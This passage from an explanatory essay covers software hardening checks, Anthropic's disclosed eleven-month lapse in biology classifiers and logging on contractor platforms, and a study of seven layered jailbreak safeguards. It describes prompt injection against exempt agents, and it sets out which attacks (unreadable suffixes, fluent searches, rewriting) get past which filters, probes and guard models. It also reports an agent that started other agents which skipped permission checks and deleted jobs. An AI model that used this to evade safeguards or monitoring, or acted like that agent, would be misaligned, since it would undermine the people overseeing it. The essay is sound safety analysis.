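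People who have only the finished program can use checksec, a script that looks for traces of each protection. *Checking application hardening with annocheck* (2021) describes how it detects canaries. Every function with a canary calls the same error routine if the canary has changed, so checksec searches the program's list of names for that routine and reports "Canary found" if it is there. However, developers usually compile a program as many separate object files and then join them, and a canary in one file is enough to put the routine's name in the list. Users therefore can't tell from the result whether the other files have canaries, or which stack-protector option the developer chose. A kernel such as FreeBSD's, with canaries in only some functions, would pass this test. A program can also fail it even though the developer switched the protection on, because a small program may contain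 no function that qualifies for a canary.

Red Hat instead records how the compiler built each part. A compiler plug-in called annobin writes the options in use into the object files, and a program called annocheck checks these notes against a list of requirements. According to *Annobin*, the manual for both tools (Clifton, 2024), the notes can include the range of addresses they apply to. This lets annocheck find a single function that the developer compiled differently, or a stretch of code with no notes at all. The plug-in also warns during the build about the misspelling of _FORTIFY_SOURCE.

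annocheck is stricter than checksec about canaries. In the list of requirements that Red Hat (2019) published, a program needs the strong stack protector or the one for all functions, so the plain option that FreeBSD used for its kernel would fail. A scan of a Fedora 34 system in the 2021 article found two video libraries in which only some functions had protection. It also found an image-editor plug-in and a programming tool whose builds had deliberately turned protection off. The scan told annocheck to ignore gaps in the notes, so it may have missed code that had none.

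A gap can appear even when the protection is present. In a case from Red Hat (2021), annocheck failed a library because a bug in annobin had lost some of the notes. Address ranges make gaps visible but also make programs noticeably larger, so annobin offers a compact format that leaves them out.

The greater limitation is that, for these protections, annocheck reads a record of the compiler options without examining the checks themselves. Its test for _FORTIFY_SOURCE looks for the setting and enough compiler optimisation to make it work. It does not measure how often the compiler found a size, so a build of Bash with 3.4% coverage could pass. For Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and Fedora's development version, annocheck accepts only level 3. Red Hat took its coverage figures from a separate GCC plug-in, which developers can run on their own code.

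Neither checksec nor annocheck's stack-protector test would have revealed CVE-2023-4039, because the option was on and the canary was in the program. annocheck can report which compiler built a program, which helps find old builds. But the main version number may not be enough to tell whether the compiler has the fix, because distributors often add fixes to older versions.

The direct way to test a check is to cause the fault it should catch. When Ubuntu's developers added the repair to GCC versions 9 to 12, they compiled small test programs with a canary in every function and deliberately overflowed a buffer in each. Their results on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, show that the program with variable-sized data now stopped with an error, as the one with fixed-size data still did. Sandiford also added tests to GCC that compare the compiler's output with the expected stack layout, so that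 a later change cannot easily reintroduce the bug. Such tests cover only the cases someone thinks to include. Every earlier GCC release for 64-bit Arm had the bug, so the tests GCC's developers ran before those releases had not exposed it.

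## Anthropic's contractor platforms: eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its Claude models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logs, which may be the only evidence that an AI safeguard didn't run. By contrast, an engineer who suspects that a compiler left out a canary can look for it in the finished program.

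Anthropic disclosed this in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the main figures.

### What the classifiers were for and who was exempt

Anthropic introduced the classifiers in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they covered only biological weapons at first. The company introduced them as a precaution because it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them.

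The protections are meant to stop people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, from getting substantial help with a weapon. Experts told Anthropic that most of the help a model could give would involve long processes that require repeated interactions. The classifiers are therefore meant mainly to make it hard to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards, and not to keep anyone from learning a single, widely available fact. Anthropic later used this view of the threat to judge how much harm the gap could have done.

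Anthropic backs up its classifiers with offline monitoring, which can be slower and more accurate because nobody is waiting for an answer. The monitoring also lets the company estimate how often harmful exchanges get past the classifiers.

Some customers have good reasons to ask for content that the classifiers block. Under the 2025 rules, an organisation could get an exemption if it had an established relationship with Anthropic and passed checks of its legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. The exemption applied only to certain classifier actions. Anthropic kept monitoring these users and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

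Anthropic has since offered one model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic system card, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology, while Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards. Only invited organisations can use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. To block fewer legitimate users, Anthropic also retrained the biology classifier after the launch, and it now stops many fewer harmless requests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

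The wrong person can end up using even a carefully vetted exemption. An exempt customer's agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, might read a web page containing hidden instructions. If the agent follows them, an attack known as prompt injection, whoever wrote them is in effect using the customer's exemption. As ai.rud.is reports, Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. Anthropic argues that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could make them do ordinary work for free, which would be easier and more profitable, yet nobody knows of a large operation that has managed it. This is reasonable evidence against a dependable method that works at scale. It is weaker evidence against an attacker who needs only one exempt agent, although that attacker might have to hijack it repeatedly for weeks.

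### One flag, two effects

AI developers pay people to compare a model's answers, converse with it and try to make it misbehave (red-teaming), then use the results to train and test the model. The vast majority of the people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could ask the models whatever they liked in open-ended conversations.

Anthropic's systems had a setting, called a flag, that stopped the classifiers from blocking a request. The flag was meant only for internal use, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and there were around 133 million exchanges.

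The same flag also turned off the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so this traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to Anthropic. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have received reports of the harmful exchanges that went through, and probably many of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers flagged one in two thousand queries on Anthropic's ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 reports, or 200 a day. The rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a later classifier and different users, but red-teamers who ask for dangerous material on purpose would tend to push the number up.

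The absence of flags could have been a clue. The path carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, so at anything like the usual flag rate, a day without flags would have been practically impossible. But to notice, someone had to count flags separately for each path and know roughly how many to expect. There was also no sudden drop to notice, because the gap opened when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers. Contractors whose job was to get harmful answers out of a model also had little reason to report that nothing blocked one.

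The contractors ended up with a broader exemption than the customers whom Anthropic had vetted:

| | Exempt customers under the 2025 rules | Contractors on the human-feedback platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the vetting | Anthropic | Outside vendors |
| What the exemption covered | Certain classifier actions | All blocking by the biology classifiers |
| Record of flagged exchanges | Monitoring continued | None |
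| Way to end it | Anthropic could turn the classifiers back on | Anthropic did not know that they were off |

Anthropic's plan for the classifiers did not address the contractor platforms. A table in the 2025 document matches each requirement of the company's safety standard with the measures that meet it. One row covers trusted users and another covers third-party environments, where the classifiers are to be "consistent across environments", but no row covers the company's own contractors.

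Vendor screening was the main remaining check on who could use the path, limiting it to people a vendor had agreed to take on. But according to the August report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two chemical and biological threat categories. It covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who seek a known kind of weapon, the people the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

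Any refusal training the model had received still applied to contractors' requests. Anthropic had added the classifiers because people can write prompts that get around such training, and red-teamers practise doing this.

### A search through 133 million exchanges

Although the flags were lost, Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations. One person reading them at ten seconds per exchange would have needed 42 years without a break, so the company had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, flag harmful biological content in every human turn from the affected period.

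Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, produced 757 of them. Red-teaming exercises accounted for 378 of the other 440. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find what the report calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

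This is useful evidence against open, careless misuse. A contractor who plainly asked for help with a weapon and got it would have left a transcript that a capable model should recognise. The contractors also couldn't have adapted their messages to the search, because it came later.

Staff checked the red-teaming transcripts less thoroughly, reading 30 and finding nothing wrong in any of them. If they drew those 30 from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in this category. Anthropic itself names a red-teaming job as a way for a threat actor to gain access, and that person's transcripts might look just like those of a colleague doing honest work. A reader can judge what someone asked and what the model answered, but often can't tell why the person wanted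 to know.

The search may also have missed harmful transcripts. The Next Web describes it as covering the human turns. If Sonnet 5 did not also have the replies, it could have missed harmless-looking questions that drew harmful answers. The search could also easily have missed a person who spread a project over many innocuous conversations, unless it combined everything that person had written.

Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs applies here too. In the exchanges that matter most, a Claude model gave dangerous help, perhaps because it did not recognise the request as dangerous. Another Claude model is more likely to overlook such a request than a request chosen at random. Anthropic may be able to measure this partly from the red-teaming exercises. If it knows which transcripts came from exercises on biological weapons, it can estimate Sonnet 5's miss rate from the share of them that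 the model failed to flag, at least for the kinds of request that red-teamers tried.

Surprisingly few transcripts were flagged, nine for every million exchanges, compared with 500 flagged queries per million in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. This is partly because one transcript can hold many exchanges, and because the production classifier also flags some harmless content. But some of the contractors were paid to ask for dangerous things, which should have raised the rate. The most likely explanation is that "high risk" was a strict standard. If so, no person would have read the transcripts that contained milder but still useful help.

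None of this would have been possible without the transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers whose data it had not kept before. That is better than keeping nothing for those customers, but after an eleven-month gap, only the last month of their traffic would be left to search.

### The API key

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people at its data-labelling vendors were using its models without permission. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that a program uses to identify itself to the models. They used the key for purposes outside their assigned work.

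The route stayed open for several weeks, and for roughly two weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found the FreeBSD overflow. No biological classifier blocked the model's answers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or break into the company's core networks.

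Anthropic's response was fast, taking ninety minutes from the tip, but the contractors had already used the key for weeks without Anthropic noticing. The exposure to Mythos Preview alone lasted more than two hundred times as long as the response.

Access controls should have kept the contractors to their assigned models and tasks, and the classifiers should have limited what anyone could get from a model. The classifiers were already off, so the flaw in the platform was enough to give the contractors Mythos Preview without either safeguard.

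This time Anthropic had logs to review, and it concluded that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. He worries far more about distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation would probably be easier to spot in the logs because it takes a lot of traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts.

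### The February rating

The *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in February 2026, while the gap was open, rated the risk that Anthropic's models would help people with limited resources produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The assessment covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that it ran only internally.

The February report covered models broadly but gave less attention to the routes by which people reach them. The August report says that its predecessor "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". For models with classifiers, the February analysis concentrated on jailbreaks. It cited bug bounties, in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, along with other red-teaming and a search for widely available universal jailbreaks. This evidence helps estimate how often the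 classifiers miss harmful requests. But the analysis was wrong about the share of harmful requests that reach the classifiers at all, which even a perfect bug bounty result would not have revealed.

Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low". (In August it also raised its separate rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", for unrelated reasons.) The size of the change is hard to judge because, as thezvi remarks about the misalignment rating, there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium". The revision does show that the earlier rating depended on an incomplete list of places where people could use the models.

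Anthropic also writes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Slow detection makes this more likely. If one such gap opened each year and lasted eleven months, an average of 0.9 gaps would be open at any given moment. If Anthropic found each gap within a week, the average would be 0.02. A single case can't establish how long gaps usually last, but an error that lasted eleven months on a path with 400,000 exchanges a day suggests that errors on quieter paths may also last a long time. thezvi similarly complains that such mistakes "often stick around so long, and get applied at such scales".

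In another example from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and also ran without monitoring. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The report also describes misconfigured filters that let research transcripts into the training data for several generations of models, although Anthropic had meant to exclude them.

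Anthropic has started to restrict settings of this kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written in response to different incidents, describes controls that will keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. With such controls, an internal setting could weaken a safeguard only if someone intended it to. They would not have helped the contractors' platforms unless Anthropic had recognised that contractors' traffic was using an internal setting.

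### How likely it is that the gap did harm

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. Its staff found no clear misuse, and the conversations were mostly short, whereas meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated use.

The length of the conversations is weak evidence because short conversations could add up to sustained use. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges over the period (133 million divided by 50,000). A better measure would be how much each person asked about dangerous biology over several weeks. The average doesn't suggest misuse, since rating answers is repetitive work, but it shows that contractors had the kind of prolonged access that Anthropic considers dangerous.

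thezvi questions whether prolonged access is even necessary. The objection is to Anthropic's view of the threat in general and does not concern the contractors in particular. Someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one problem or a few, and a single conversation could then make a substantial difference. Anthropic's 2025 document lends this some support, since it says that such projects often have "one or more bottleneck steps". It does not follow that a model could get someone past the bottleneck in one conversation. The steps are also skill-intensive and prone to failure, and a person who fails in the laboratory would probably have to come back with more questions.

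A stronger reason to think the gap did little harm is that hardly anyone could have planned to use it. Anthropic did not know the classifiers were off, so a would-be attacker outside the company had no obvious way to know either. Someone could have taken a job with a vendor in the hope of weaker safeguards, or discovered the gap while working there. But very few people want to make biological weapons, so there was unlikely to be one among 50,000 contractors. This argument does not apply once users learn of a gap.

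The gap also became more dangerous over time. In May 2025 Anthropic was not sure that its best model needed the classifiers. By April 2026 contractors with the API key could use Mythos Preview, a far more capable model. An hour of unrestricted access was probably more useful to an attacker at the end of the period than at the start, a difference that a count of exchanges doesn't capture.

Anthropic's critics do not claim that the gap led to an attack. thezvi accepts "low" as a reasonable rating for biological risk and thinks the company is right to worry most about similar mistakes. ai.rud.is says the failure should not be judged by its outcome, and argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical control "that also silenced its own logging is not a minor incident". The two positions are compatible, because even if those eleven months passed without harm, the lost logging still matters for how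 long the next gap might last.

The public account of the gap comes from Anthropic itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it covers the part of the report on misaligned models, not the part on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can request an external review of the whole report but had not done so when the report came out.

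## Seven jailbreak safeguards around one model

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the classifiers blocked nothing because a setting had turned them off. A safeguard can also run on every prompt and still fail to stop any prompts of a certain kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who supplied the formula for the joint miss rate of two layers, measured this in a stack of seven safeguards around one small language model. They attacked each safeguard separately and then the whole stack.

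The model was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which dates from 2023 and has weak refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because they needed safeguard failures to compare. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses much more readily. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set of 100 forbidden behaviours with a matching set of harmless requests.

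### What each safeguard examines

Two of the seven safeguards check only the surface of the prompt. The likelihood filter uses the target model to calculate the probability of each short stretch of text and blocks text that is too improbable. The token-anomaly check computes a statistic from the prompt's tokens (the word fragments a model takes as input) without using a model.

The guard model is a separate language model with eight billion parameters, trained to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy. Two probes use the target model's activations, one taking them from a middle layer of the network and the other from an early layer.

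The last two safeguards change the target's output rather than block prompts. The refusal-priming prompt is a fixed instruction that makes the target more likely to refuse. The perturbation aggregator alters some characters in several copies of the prompt, has the target answer each copy, and sorts the answers into refusals and compliance. It then returns an answer from the larger group. This should help if jailbreaks stop working when a few characters change.

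Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds for the filter, the anomaly check and the probes so that each safeguard would block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

The harmful prompts were of three kinds. A plain prompt is the request as written. A suffix prompt adds an unreadable string of characters to it. A fluent prompt is readable text produced by an automated search that adapts to the safeguard it faces. The table gives the share of each kind that the five blocking safeguards stopped on Vicuna.

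| Safeguard | Plain | Suffix | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood filter ran on every prompt at the same threshold and stopped all the suffix prompts but no others. It detects improbable text, which includes unreadable strings but not clearly written requests for something harmful. The filter therefore applies only when text looks odd, whether or not the request is harmful. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who review jailbreak safeguards in *SoK*, also describe such filters as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes.

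An average over attacks hides which ones a safeguard stops. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against five representative attacks and found that a likelihood filter cut attack success by 19% on average. A filter that stopped one of the five completely and had no effect on the other four would average 20%, but someone who read only the average might expect a little protection against every attack.

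The token-anomaly check never fired on any of the three kinds of prompt. An operator's list of active safeguards would still have included it, because it was running and configured by the same rule as the others.

The middle-layer probe failed differently, because its score is related to harm. Given a random pair of one plain harmful prompt and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But the fluent attack lowered its scores enough to put every attacked prompt below the threshold, which is a wrong judgement in the terms used earlier. The early-layer probe barely measures harm. It told two collections of harmless text apart more reliably than it told harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it mostly detects subject matter.

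Only the guard model worked against all three kinds of prompt. With no safeguard, the fluent attack got a harmful answer in 74% of attempts. It succeeded in 3% with the guard model, 65% with the perturbation aggregator, and 72% to 75% with each of the other five safeguards.

### Three questions that sound alike

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers have confused three separate questions about how safeguards fail together. The first is whether an attacker who can write a new prompt for each safeguard can get the same harmful behaviours past each one. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the two-layer formula is about. The third is how much gets through when someone attacks the assembled stack.

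The answers can be far apart. Suppose safeguards A and B protect against the same ten behaviours. An attacker writes one set of prompts against A and another against B, and both sets succeed for the same eight behaviours. Counted by behaviour, A and B always fail together, so the correlation is 1.

Both safeguards then receive all 16 successful prompts. If A blocks every prompt written against B, and B blocks every prompt written against A, no prompt gets past both and the correlation is −1.

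Finally, if the attacker works on A and B together and finds new prompts that get past both for three of the ten behaviours, the stack lets through 30%. The earlier estimates were 80% from the separate attacks and zero from the exchange of prompts.

Real safeguards can behave a little like A and B. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), one type of attack got past a safety classifier 47% of the time, but a second detector that the attack had not targeted caught 75.5% of those evasions. About 12% of the attacks got past both. That figure doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed if it targeted both detectors at once.

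Alotaibi and Ahmed admit to this confusion in an earlier version of their study, where they described defences that "fail on the same inputs" even though the inputs had been different for each defence.

### Agreement with no safeguard present

Alotaibi and Ahmed first looked at correlations between safeguards by behaviour. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these correlations look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

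But the attack might succeed on the same behaviours even without safeguards, because some behaviours are easier to elicit from a model than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the fluent attack against the bare model three times and compared the runs. The average correlation between two runs was 0.620.

Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards scored above 0.620, the baseline from comparing repeat runs of the same attack against an unprotected model. The highest exceeded it by 0.026. The three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the uncertainty interval for a pair was typically 0.343 wide, so the differences were too small to distinguish any pair of safeguards from the baseline.

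Alotaibi and Ahmed used the bare model's results to measure how easy each behaviour was, so that they could see how much of the agreement came from the behaviours. When they held this ease constant, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a fitted statistical model, the same cause accounted for 83% of the correlation. Variation in difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee used to explain why separately written programs fail together, therefore accounts for most of the correlation here too.

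The safeguards do not fail independently, since the correlations were still near 0.6. If an attack gets past each of two safeguards for 74% of behaviours, it would get past both for 55% if failures were independent, but for 66% with a correlation of 0.585. The developer faces those extra 11 percentage points whether they come from the safeguards or from the behaviours. The baseline shows only that highly correlated failures do not prove that two mechanisms share a flaw.

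The answer to the second question suggests a simpler reason for these numbers. For one of the three runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on all 800 prompts that the searches had produced (100 against each safeguard and 100 against the bare model). The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800. The anomaly check blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

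The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe work in completely different ways, but neither did anything. Both passed on the model's output unchanged, so their correlation was exactly 1.000. Each also had a correlation of 1.000 with the bare model, which had no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the bare model in any such comparison, because without it a reader would mistake this result for a shared blind spot.

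Including the bare model also shows when block rates overstate the protection a safeguard adds. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed against the unprotected model, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's.

### The stack as a whole

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict the stack's failures by counting the behaviours for which every separate attack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacking six stacks directly.

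| Stack | Got through | Predicted from separate tests | Got past the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal priming | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

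The prediction was too optimistic for every stack except the full one, where too little got through for the test to detect a difference. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack beat its best member by about 7 percentage points, less than half the gain predicted from the separate tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack is a better explanation, at least for the pairs. The likelihood filter and the anomaly check can only block, so any prompt that gets past both must also get past each one, and the pair can't truly be weaker than the separate tests imply. The same is true of the two probes. The prediction is lower because it requires two separate searches to succeed on the same behaviour. Against the bare model, one search succeeds for 74% of behaviours, but two searches both succeed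 for only 67% (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). The predictions for the pairs were 59% to 67%, so requiring two successes produces a gap of about the right size even with no safeguards.

This makes the prediction no safer to use, because it still overstates how well the stack protects the model. Adding safeguards increases the error because more searches have to succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite work that defeated a whole safeguard pipeline in stages.

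Interactions between safeguards are clear in false refusals, which don't depend on the attack search. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the 100 harmless requests through each safeguard and counted a refusal whenever the safeguard blocked a request or the model declined it. The bare model refused 8%. With a single safeguard, the rate ranged from 8% to 39%, and was highest with the refusal-priming prompt. For 60% of the requests, at least one of the seven set-ups refused, so the predicted rate for the whole stack was 60%, but the actual rate was 83%.

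No safeguard had refused any of the extra 23 requests when it worked alone. Refusal priming changes the model's instructions, and the aggregator then changes the prompt and takes a vote, so the model answers under conditions that neither creates alone. Other researchers had designed a second set of 400 harmless requests to provoke unnecessary refusals. The separate results implied that the stack would refuse 90% of these, but it refused 398 (99.5%).

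The harmless requests are deliberately awkward, and ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. Even so, the full set of safeguards compares poorly with the guard model alone, which let through 3% of the attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards did not measurably improve protection against the fluent attack, and it raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%.

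Other stacks do much better. The strongest combination that Luo and Han tested used several guard models and only one safeguard that modifies the prompt. It reduced attack success by 97% on two older models, and by 100% and 96% on two newer ones. On the newer models, it rejected about 8% of 250 harmless requests that looked sensitive. However, the attacks did not adapt to the defences, because Luo and Han chose them for how well they worked on unprotected models. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks designed for a particular defence. Their result shows that layering need not make a model useless, but it probably overstates how well the stack would resist an attacker who had studied it.

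### The guard model under a different attack

The guard model appeared to be the most useful safeguard against the first family of attacks, which succeeded against it in 3% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second family, in which a language model rewrites the request. These attacks tested about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts and succeeded far less often than the first family against the other six safeguards, but they succeeded against the guard model in 19% of attempts.

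The rewriting attack succeeded more often despite its smaller search budget, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found the likely reason in the prompts. The fluent attack assembled its text from stock framing sentences, which the guard model classified as a jailbreak attempt, but the guard classified the rewritten requests as harmless. Fifty-five attempts got past the guard only under the rewriting attack, and 6 did so only under the fluent one.

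The guard may have added little protection against the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that it is not useless because 81% of the attempts still failed against it, but 78% failed against the bare model with no safeguard at all. The guard's contribution may therefore have been as little as three percentage points, which is well within chance. It could also have been larger, since Alotaibi and Ahmed put more searching into the attacks on safeguards than into those on the bare model.

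Refusal priming showed the opposite pattern. The fluent attack's success rate stayed at 75%, but the rewriting attack succeeded in only 7% of attempts. This is the study's best argument for layering, because the guard model and refusal priming were each strong where the other was weak. Anyone who had tested only the fluent attack would have rejected refusal priming. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the two safeguards together, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain. The priming prompt also made the model refuse 39% of harmless requests, which is a major drawback of adding it.

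Comparing pairs of safeguards gave the same result under the rewriting attack. The baseline fell to 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded it, by 0.030.

In other tests, guard models' scores also depend heavily on the prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, including 145 written for the study. The most accurate model overall correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but 33.8% of the new ones, while another model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the guard models had seen the public prompts during training. That may partly explain the drops, but many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which could make them harder for any classifier.

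Young also found that two guard models sometimes wrote harmful content instead of returning a verdict. A guard model is also a language model, so a prompt that misleads the model it protects can also mislead the guard.

The probes may work better than Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest. Anthropic's probe uses every layer of the network and monitors the answer as well as the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that it let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, and that averaging its score with a small text classifier's worked better than using either alone. Unlike Alotaibi and Ahmed's fluent attack, the recorded attempts could not adapt to the probe they were tested against. Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the finished system, and they found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is compatible with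 Alotaibi and Ahmed's results because the fluent attack used probe scores, which these people could not see. Google's researchers, however, write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that all their probes and classifiers are "far from saturating" the detection of requests for help with cyberattacks.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse, which an attack's success rate doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues describe two general kinds of evasion, one that hides the request from an input classifier and one that disguises the answer from an output classifier. When they applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that somebody could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

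### Who decides that an attack succeeded

All these success rates depend on a grader, usually another language model, that classifies answers as harmful or not. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked theirs more thoroughly than is usual. When they graded the same answer twice, the verdict changed 4.7% of the time, so they graded each answer five times and took the majority verdict. A grader from a different developer gave the same verdict on 78% to 87% of the answers in three samples.

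The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the second grader for these, and it judged 167 of them harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks, as a simple script might, would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers, mostly the difficult ones, without seeing how they had been graded. The researcher found 494 harmful answers and the graders had found 402, so the published success rates may be somewhat low. With the human labels, the baseline correlation fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded it. The central result still holds, and no plausible amount of grading error could explain the difference between 74% and 3%. The smaller differences between the weaker safeguards are less certain.

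Less careful studies could reach the wrong conclusion about a safeguard. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 answers and the same instructions. The share of answers they marked as compliance with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smallest graders tended to label harmful answers "evasive". One of them marked none of a second model's 900 answers as compliance, yet it agreed with a reference grader on 78% of them because most were plain refusals. A developer who relied on that grader would have concluded that a failing safeguard was perfect. Bin Safi suggests publishing how many answers received each label, which takes no extra work and would have made the zero obvious.

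Graders can err in the other direction too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful and people then labelled. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other automated judges did little better than chance. This is partly because the selection left out all the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right. But success rates depend on the harder cases that remained.

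The judges also tended to be wrong about the same answers. On some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously, but people disagreed with them. Taking a vote among more judges is therefore a weak remedy, as adding more safeguards can be when they fail on the same requests.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the grader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which an attack graded by a set of written rules was scored as successful 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer instead of Haiku.

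### Where the measurement runs out

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one stack in one order on one set of 100 behaviours, using two small models that are several years old. They considered only single-prompt attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* points out that this leaves open how safeguards fail together around agents that use tools. The percentages are not reliable estimates for a commercial system. The likelihood filter's inability to detect attacks written in readable text is safer to generalise, since it follows from what the filter computes.

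Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama-2 but concluded that the comparison could not settle anything on this model. The fluent attack succeeded against the bare model in only about 15% of attempts, which left few successes to compare. After two runs, the baseline correlation was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which appeared to confirm the result from Vicuna. After a third run, the baseline fell to 0.304, with estimates ranging from 0.171 to 0.504, and eight pairs exceeded it. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the correlation on Llama-2, about half the share on Vicuna.

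Llama-2 wrongly refused half of the harmless requests before any safeguards were added and all of them once all seven were in place.

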